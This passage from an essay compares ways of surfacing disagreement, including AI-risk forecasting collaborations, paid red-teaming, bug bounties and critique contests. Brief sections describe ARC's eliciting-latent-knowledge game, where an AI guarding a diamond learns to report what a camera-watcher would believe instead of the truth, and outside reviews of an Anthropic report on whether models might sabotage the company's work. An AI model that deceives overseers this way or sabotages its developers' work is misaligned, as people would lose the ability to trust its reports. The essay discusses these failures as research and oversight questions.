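The forecasts were also unreliable. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first. When worried participants spent ten minutes on it, their median forecast of catastrophe if those disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, which was lower than their forecast if the disasters didn't happen.

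### A disagreement about when

One participant suggested a survey, which did more to locate the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

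The survey also covered a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in well-being. The worried group put the chance of such an outcome before 2100 at 35%, and the sceptics put it at 7.6%. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%. Many sceptics thought AI was dangerous but expected the danger to come later. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

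Definitions caused some of the remaining trouble. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* thought that extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and that the focus on extinction might be misleading. The commenter also asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers who served them well. A worried reader and a relaxed one could give the same date for AI displacing humans while having opposite outcomes in mind.

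### Whose short-term forecasts were better

All 11 sceptics had taken part in the institute's larger 2022 tournament, with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. On four measures of that progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%.

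The experts' faith in technology served them less well when they forecast the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a formula that extended existing trends.

People's accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to how worried they were about long-term risks. The experts' better record on AI is a reason to listen to them about the next few years of AI, but it doesn't show who is right about 2100. It also doesn't measure the accuracy of the worried group of 2023, because the institute recruited that group separately.

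### The 2021 conversations

The Olympiad result also settled a forecast made in a much less structured exercise. In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Soares, both of MIRI, held long typed conversations with Ngo, Christiano, Shah and others, and MIRI published the transcripts. The participants spoke for themselves, whereas Soares used invented characters the following year.

Yudkowsky argued to Ngo that any AI able to make plans good enough to stop other people from building dangerous AI would be dangerous itself. Ngo thought AI might do a lot of useful research before it reached that point. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether progress would be gradual, the crux AI Impacts had found in its interviews two years earlier.

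Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find something to bet on because they expected much the same from the next few years. They eventually compared forecasts for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. An AI did reach the gold standard in 2025, so a reader who had trusted both men equally should now favour the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's forecast by about two to one. This is useful but weak evidence about whether AI will make a sudden leap later.

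One reader called it a waste that nobody had systematically used the community's own tools for resolving disagreements, such as double crux, in which two people look for a single claim on which both their positions depend. The reader thought everyone could have used these tools to get a short, precise account of where the participants disagreed.

The institute's project suggests that the reader was right to want such an account, since its report shows within a few pages which questions would change whose minds. It also suggests that a systematic search might not have brought Yudkowsky and Christiano much closer to agreement. Unlike a table of forecasts, the transcripts let readers follow the reasoning and object to a particular step.

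### Opponents who wrote down what they agreed on

In April 2025 two groups published widely read and very different accounts of the future of AI. In "AI 2027", AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will spread gradually, as those of electricity and the internet did. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", notes that the public came to see the two groups as the "fast" people and the "slow" people.

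That July, one author from each side attended a two-day workshop and tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future, but to their surprise they couldn't. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who was also there, then drafted a statement of what the two sides shared, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

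The statement has 11 points. Both sides expect AI systems to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own, that independent auditors should test the most advanced models, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

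Much of the apparent disagreement between the "AI 2027" authors and Narayanan and Kapoor was about whether one condition would be met. Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until it can do virtually everything that the best people can, and that it wouldn't be normal if such AI arrived within ten years. The "AI 2027" authors think it probably will, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anybody can build such AI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from slow contact with the real world.

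This suggests that one crux is whether AI that improves itself would run into limits outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement. But neither side gave a probability for that, so nobody can calculate how much it would change their views, as Rosenberg and colleagues could for Blake and Yael. The authors said they were working on measures that would show early which future was arriving.

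A joint statement can't reveal mistakes that both sides make. All five authors expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Someone who expected faster progress than either side might have challenged that prediction.

Both groups have also described the limits of compromise. The AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, published a guide to their essay that explains why a middle ground is hard to find and how commitment to one worldview makes another hard to understand. Rosenberg and colleagues came to a similar view of their participants. The worried group trusted long theoretical arguments about unprecedented events, while the sceptics thought such arguments usually fail and the world tends to change slowly.

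### What an hour buys

If the median hours are close to the averages, the 22 forecasters spent about 1,200 hours in total. That doesn't include the time staff spent moderating some 35 calls, writing the questions and analysing the answers. The invented post about planted faults caused a net loss of 47 hours, so the forecasters' time equals the loss from about 25 such posts.

Nobody kept comparable records for real posts. Segerie's post on interpretability drew 92 comments, which took 46 hours to write at a guess of half an hour each, but the time that Segerie and thousands of readers may have spent is unknown. Nobody recorded forecasts before and after, either. Shah's reply to Soares and the debate between Segerie and Bushnaq each came close to a crux, arguably in far fewer hours than the forecasting project took, but we can't tell how much of either disagreement resolving that crux would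 settle.

The other two methods are no better documented. The 2021 participants didn't publish their hours. Two days at a workshop would be roughly 16 hours for each of the three authors who went, or 48 in total, not counting drafting. None of these projects had a comparison group that tried to find the same disagreements by publishing something provocative.

But part of the forecasters' method is quick enough to try before writing a post. An author and one opponent can each write down how likely they think the main claim is, how likely some future finding is, and how likely they would think the claim was if that finding turned up. At ten minutes per question, which is what the forecasters spent on most of theirs, three possible findings would take the two of them an hour altogether. The answers would be rough, as the question about two disasters shows, but the author would learn whether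 the opponent disagrees about the claim, the evidence to expect, or what that evidence would mean.

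## Red-teaming and paid criticism

An author without a willing opponent can pay someone to act as one. Red-teaming means assigning or paying people to find faults in a plan, paper or system. According to FORRT's *Red Teams*, the term comes from a military practice in which a red team attacks and a blue team defends.

Someone who has a paper red-teamed commissions particular critics, gives them a fixed version, and agrees beforehand to respond. The rule for which faults count is also agreed beforehand. By contrast, someone who posts a provocation can't know who will answer or which sentence they will pick. A red-teamed paper also doesn't need to overstate its case, because the critics have already agreed to attack the careful version.

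In the experiments on appointed critics, people discounted objections from someone playing a role. This should matter less when a critic reports that a line of code drops a third of the data, because the code's owner can check the line. Red-teaming therefore suits checkable faults better than questions of judgement, such as which research direction is most promising.

### Running one

For a paper or a research plan, the procedure might go like this:

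1. Start early. A fault in a plan takes an edit to fix, but a fault in a finished study may take another study.
2. Freeze one version and hand over everything behind it, including data, code and materials.
3. Write down which faults would be critical, with examples, and what the critics can ignore.
4. Appoint an arbiter with no stake in the result.
5. Choose critics for different skills, such as statistics, programming and knowledge of the subject, and include an outsider.
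6. Pay each critic for their time, perhaps with a bonus for every critical fault, and set a deadline.
7. Answer every report in writing. The arbiter merges duplicates and decides which faults are critical.
8. Publish the reports, the answers and the changes, and list anything that nobody checked.

Before running their comparison, the people who planned to test ten auditing tools on planted and accidental faults could define a critical fault in their study as anything that could change how many tools rank in the top three for both kinds of fault. A critic who noticed that the accidental faults were all much easier to find would earn the bonus, but one who thought that auditing was a waste of time would not, even if they were right.

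### Paying people to look

In 2020 the psychologist Nicholas Coles and three colleagues volunteered a manuscript for criticism when they were about to send it to a journal. Twenty-two people offered to criticise it, and the organisers randomly chose five, covering five kinds of expertise. Each got $200, three weeks and full access to the data and code. The organisers also gave charity $100 for every error that might invalidate a conclusion and $10 or $20 for every minor one (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020, *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*).

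The five critics sent in 107 reports. Coles had picked Ruben Arslan as the arbiter because Arslan had been sceptical of his research plans. Arslan counted 18 separate critical issues, five of them major. Two of the major issues were previously unknown limitations of a key manipulation, something the experimenters had deliberately varied. Coles and his colleagues held the paper back and began a new study.

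The $660 in donations brought the cost of the exercise to $1,660, or $332 for each major error. This excludes the time Arslan and the authors spent on 107 reports. If each critic worked one eight-hour day, they spent 40 hours in total, nearly as many as the 47 wasted because of the invented forum post. Few forum posts deserve this much checking, but a study that would take months to repeat might. Lakens and Tiokhin had no comparison with ordinary peer review, so they conclude only that such an exercise can be done.

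The critics said that the donations hadn't motivated them much, but that they were happy to look for errors for decent pay. In *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)* (2020), the member chosen for miscellaneous skills admits, "I do not know a thing about psychology". This critic had found that people frown on even constructive criticism, and was also excited to be able to criticise freely. The organisers had decided against offering co-authorship, because a critic who hopes to be an author has a reason not to report fatal errors in the paper.

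Paying critics a fixed fee lets a researcher know how many people checked the work, which paying for each error does not. Arslan had offered a bounty for mistakes in his own published work and received few reports. In *Get your research project reviewed by The Red Team* (2020), he points out that he probably hears only from people who find something, whereas Coles would know how many had looked. If a careful reader has a 50% chance of spotting a particular fault, the chance that five paid readers working separately all miss it is about 3%. When an open bounty brings in no reports, it may be because nobody read the paper.

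Bonuses can direct effort towards the faults that matter most. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) finds that Google received more high-value reports after it sharply raised its rewards for reporting security flaws in 2024.

### Getting authors to agree

The ERROR programme, which psychologists at the University of Bern began in 2024, pays reviewers to look for mistakes in influential published psychology papers. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, a reviewer gets up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the errors. The paper's authors get 250 francs for answering questions and supplying data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

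The reviewer therefore earns more if an error is serious and the authors earn more if it isn't, so somebody else has to judge how serious it is. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR*, the programme's staff make that judgement, and authors commit to taking appropriate action when the staff recommend it. The staff also choose the papers and recruit the reviewers. When a commenter on *The ERROR project*, a 2025 blog post, suggested that authors might plant mistakes for a friend to find and split the money, the organisers replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or reviewers.

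In the first review, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack checked a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel and found a coding mistake in a figure, some overlooked studies and some miscopied numbers, none of which affected the results. In The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, Poldrack says this was more fun than peer review because he only had to judge whether the work was correct, not whether it was well designed. He checked a tenth of the studies the paper reviewed. Wessel's trainees then rechecked all of them and found more mistakes, but also introduced some new ones.

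Wessel had known one of the programme's founders since college, and he chose to offer a paper he had written alone so that no former student would suffer if it was wrong. Most authors are harder to persuade. By August 2024, the programme had selected 134 papers and obtained consent for only 17. Authors who agree may well be the ones who expect to pass, in which case the programme will underestimate how common serious errors are. Good reviewers are also scarce, and many are junior researchers who could harm their careers by criticising senior ones, a risk that a payment of a thousand francs doesn't remove.

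The programme needed to publish a review about every two weeks to reach its target of 100 in four years. By July 2025, 14 months after its first review, it had published four. One of them found a major error that affected a core conclusion, according to *The ERROR project*. Asking authors for consent makes them more cooperative, but it has so far kept the programme from reviewing most of the papers it selected.

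### When false reports cost nothing to send

Curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and billions of devices use it. In 2019 the curl project began paying outsiders to report security flaws. It eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or a little over $1,000 each, which is cheap for such widely used software.

Then people began using language models to write plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that more than 15% of reports had once been genuine, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. Three or four members of his small security team read each report, often for half an hour or more. If three people each spent half an hour on a report, the team would spend about 10 person-hours to find each real flaw at the old rate, and at least 30 at the new one. Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026 to remove the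 incentive to send in rubbish.

AI was only part of the problem. In 2025 a researcher carefully used AI tools to compile a long list of possible bugs in curl, and the developers made about 50 fixes as a result. The bounty paid only for true reports, but false ones took almost no time to send, so people could expect to earn more by sending as many as possible. The Red Team Challenge had only five critics and paid each the same fee whatever they reported, so they had no such incentive. STOC's compulsory videos deal with a similar flood of submissions by giving authors more work.

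It is hard to know how typical curl's experience was. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) collected 9,942 publicly disclosed reports from HackerOne, a large bounty platform, and only 1,400 of them (14%) were invalid, but companies have little reason to disclose worthless reports. The people who read the reports may also be different from those who offer the money. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) studied how volunteers handle reports when their projects are on huntr, a platform that pays outsiders to find flaws in free software. These maintainers often have no security training and little or no money for bounties of their own. A platform like this pays for the reports but leaves most of the work of reading them to the maintainers.

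### What a contest's rules invite

Paying for criticism of ideas is harder than paying for bug reports, because nobody can test an idea by running it. In 2022 the EA Forum held a contest for criticism of effective altruism. In *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming*, Lizka, Joshua and Fin wrote that they expected people to produce too little good criticism, given its value. *Announcing a contest* promised $100,000 in prizes and said that people who nominated someone else's winning work might also get a reward. The judges received 341 entries and awarded a total of $120,000 to 31 of them.

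The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two entries. In one, Bates rebuilt the model that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses to compare charities, and criticised it for not calculating how uncertain its results were. The judges admired the work but weren't sure it should change any of GiveWell's recommendations. They also gave $20,000 to Jennifer Lin for a review of an influential forecast of when AI would transform the world.

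In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the organisers for paying for public criticism, but argued that they were steering people towards safe targets. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought effective altruism took for granted, such as utilitarianism and the importance of its reputation. He expected the contest to welcome criticism of tactics but discourage criticism of these assumptions.

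Mowshowitz's evidence was the wording of the rules. The organisers said they wanted to reward work by how much it changed their minds about something important. They also listed seven virtues they would look for, including being constructive and relevant to action. He asked why they needed the list if changing minds was the aim. He thought that asking for constructive criticism is a common way to prevent criticism, because people who have noticed a problem but can't solve it keep quiet. He conceded that the literal text didn't forbid deeper criticism, and that much of his case was about the impression it gave.

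At least one judge basically agreed with him. The winners only partly support his view, since another $20,000 prize went to Lukas Gloor's proposal for rethinking how the movement reasons about future people, and several smaller prizes went to criticism of the movement as a whole. A different judge, who read 170 entries, suggested that fundamental criticism might also fail to win because it takes about three years to change people's minds, and by then they have forgotten where they read it.

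One entry that won no prize argued that the movement was ignoring a conflict of interest in its reliance on the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. A judge later listed it among the entries worth highlighting, but had been unsure whether to include it. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022, soon after the results, and a court later convicted him of fraud. The entry hadn't alleged fraud, and a prize might have made no difference. But the judges rewarded what they could recognise as valuable at the time, and they belonged to the movement that was overlooking the problem.

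The judge who read 170 entries also noticed that most entrants made the same points, some of which dated from 2011. The contest had led some entrants to present disagreements or small improvements as hostile criticism. Paying for criticism can therefore encourage people to argue one-sidedly even if nobody asks them to.

Funders can also reward criticism that they didn't commission. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, ran a contest in 2023 for challenges to its own views on AI, with first prizes of $50,000. It separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to those views. One reader commenting on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind, and another feared that the choice of winners made the funder look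 less worried about AI. A prize shows that judges thought an argument was good, but not whether they now believe its conclusion.

### A contest with a definite test

Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) set a more exact rule for its early 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge. Its researchers worked by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training an AI to report what it knows, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method would fail. The builder has to change the method, and the breaker tries again.

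ARC's main example was an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the cameras will show, and people want to ask it whether the diamond is really there. The builder might suggest training it on cases where people already know the answer. The breaker replies that the AI could learn to say whatever a person watching the cameras would believe. Those answers would be right in every training case but wrong if a thief had tampered with the cameras.

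ARC published the counterexamples it already knew and offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a proposal that survived all of them. A proposal could win without solving the problem, as long as defeating it required a new counterexample. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions worth $1,000 each. It spent $274,000 in total. It also published counterexamples to the main ideas in the winning proposals.

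In this contest, ARC paid for proposals and supplied the criticism itself. It published the objections it already knew, which saved everyone from rediscovering them, whereas a deliberately one-sided argument leaves them out to see who will notice. One possible failure was enough to reject a proposal, even if that failure was unlikely, so ARC might have rejected methods that would usually work. A proposal's survival also showed only that the people trying to break it hadn't thought of a way it could fail.

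### Asking for criticism before giving your own

In December 2022 Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to get independent criticism without paying for it. OpenAI had published a plan for aligning AI, roughly by building AI systems that could help with alignment research. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote that the two disagreed with the plan but strongly approved of OpenAI for publishing one. Soares and Yudkowsky were considering publishing their objections, and challenged readers to make that post superfluous by writing down their own objections first. If readers raised the same objections on their own, the field would depend less on two people. Many readers might have deferred to the two if they had published first.

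One reader of OpenAI's alignment plan argued that an AI able to help with alignment research would help at least as much with building more powerful AI. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, had answered that AI would soon speed up that work anyway, but the reader thought this didn't show that the plan was safe. OpenAI also expected alignment research to be easier to judge than to produce. The reader pointed out that experts still disagreed about which existing research was any good, and suggested that OpenAI say which kinds of research it wanted from its AI assistants and how it would judge the results.

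These are specific objections to the careful version of a plan, and nobody had to exaggerate to get them. They weren't wholly independent, though, because the critique quotes four items from "AGI Ruin", which Yudkowsky had published six months earlier. The reader also ran out of time before answering all of Leike's counterarguments. Nobody was paying for the work, and OpenAI hadn't agreed to respond to it.

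In the same post, Bensinger reported Yudkowsky's impression that two other companies, Anthropic and DeepMind, had no alignment plan at all, and challenged them to publish one. A commenter asked why he hadn't shown the companies the draft first. Another replied that expecting writers to do this doubles or triples the effort of publishing anything about an organisation, and had already kept important criticism from appearing. Bensinger agreed, and added that people in effective altruism should be more willing to make mistakes in public and let others correct them.

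His critic answered that this was good advice for newcomers but not for Bensinger's employer, MIRI, whose staff were well known and did this for a living. Unlike most readers, they could easily reach the companies. People would also take their mistakes seriously, which might discourage less prominent people from disagreeing. To encourage open discussion, they could look for promising but flawed work by unknown writers and say what was good about it. The critic's argument is stronger. Requiring everyone to consult the companies would silence some people, but MIRI could have sent two emails without imposing that requirement on others.

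### Who has to act on the answer

AI companies have begun to let outsiders review their risk assessments. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against human interests, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not zero. The testing organisation METR and Evan Hubinger's team inside Anthropic reviewed the report, and both saw material that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR could question the report's writers, who revised drafts in response. In its published review, METR agreed with the overall conclusion but criticised some of the reasoning.

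OpenAI made a similar arrangement that year before releasing a model whose weights anyone could download. Outside experts, including METR, reviewed how the company had tested the model's risks, and OpenAI later explained which of their recommendations it had and had not adopted. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to require outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances. The reviewers must have no major conflict of interest, see all or nearly all of the text, and comment on it publicly.

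METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits from them. Refusing payment makes it less dependent on pleasing the companies, but it still needs their permission to see anything confidential. The companies also decide what to do about the reviews. If a review is published, other people can see whether a company has ignored an objection, and perhaps embarrass it, but in these arrangements the reviewer has no power to stop a release.

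A red team can have access to the people in charge and still not change their minds. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel by attacking in 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a unit to argue against its own assessments. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, wrote in 2007 that the unit's staff were experienced, respected officers whose memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the unit warned several times in the weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas might soon start a conflict. Senior officers went on believing that Hamas was deterred, and its attack that day killed about 1,200 people.

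The unit had a definite target, official standing and senior readers, but apparently nobody had to do anything when it issued a warning. Its job may also have made its warnings easier to dismiss. If a unit argues against every assessment, right or wrong, commanders learn nothing from its disagreement and have to judge each memo by its contents. Putting the army on alert after every memo would be far too expensive. A cheaper rule would have required commanders to write down what they would expect to see if the warning were true, and send someone to look for it.
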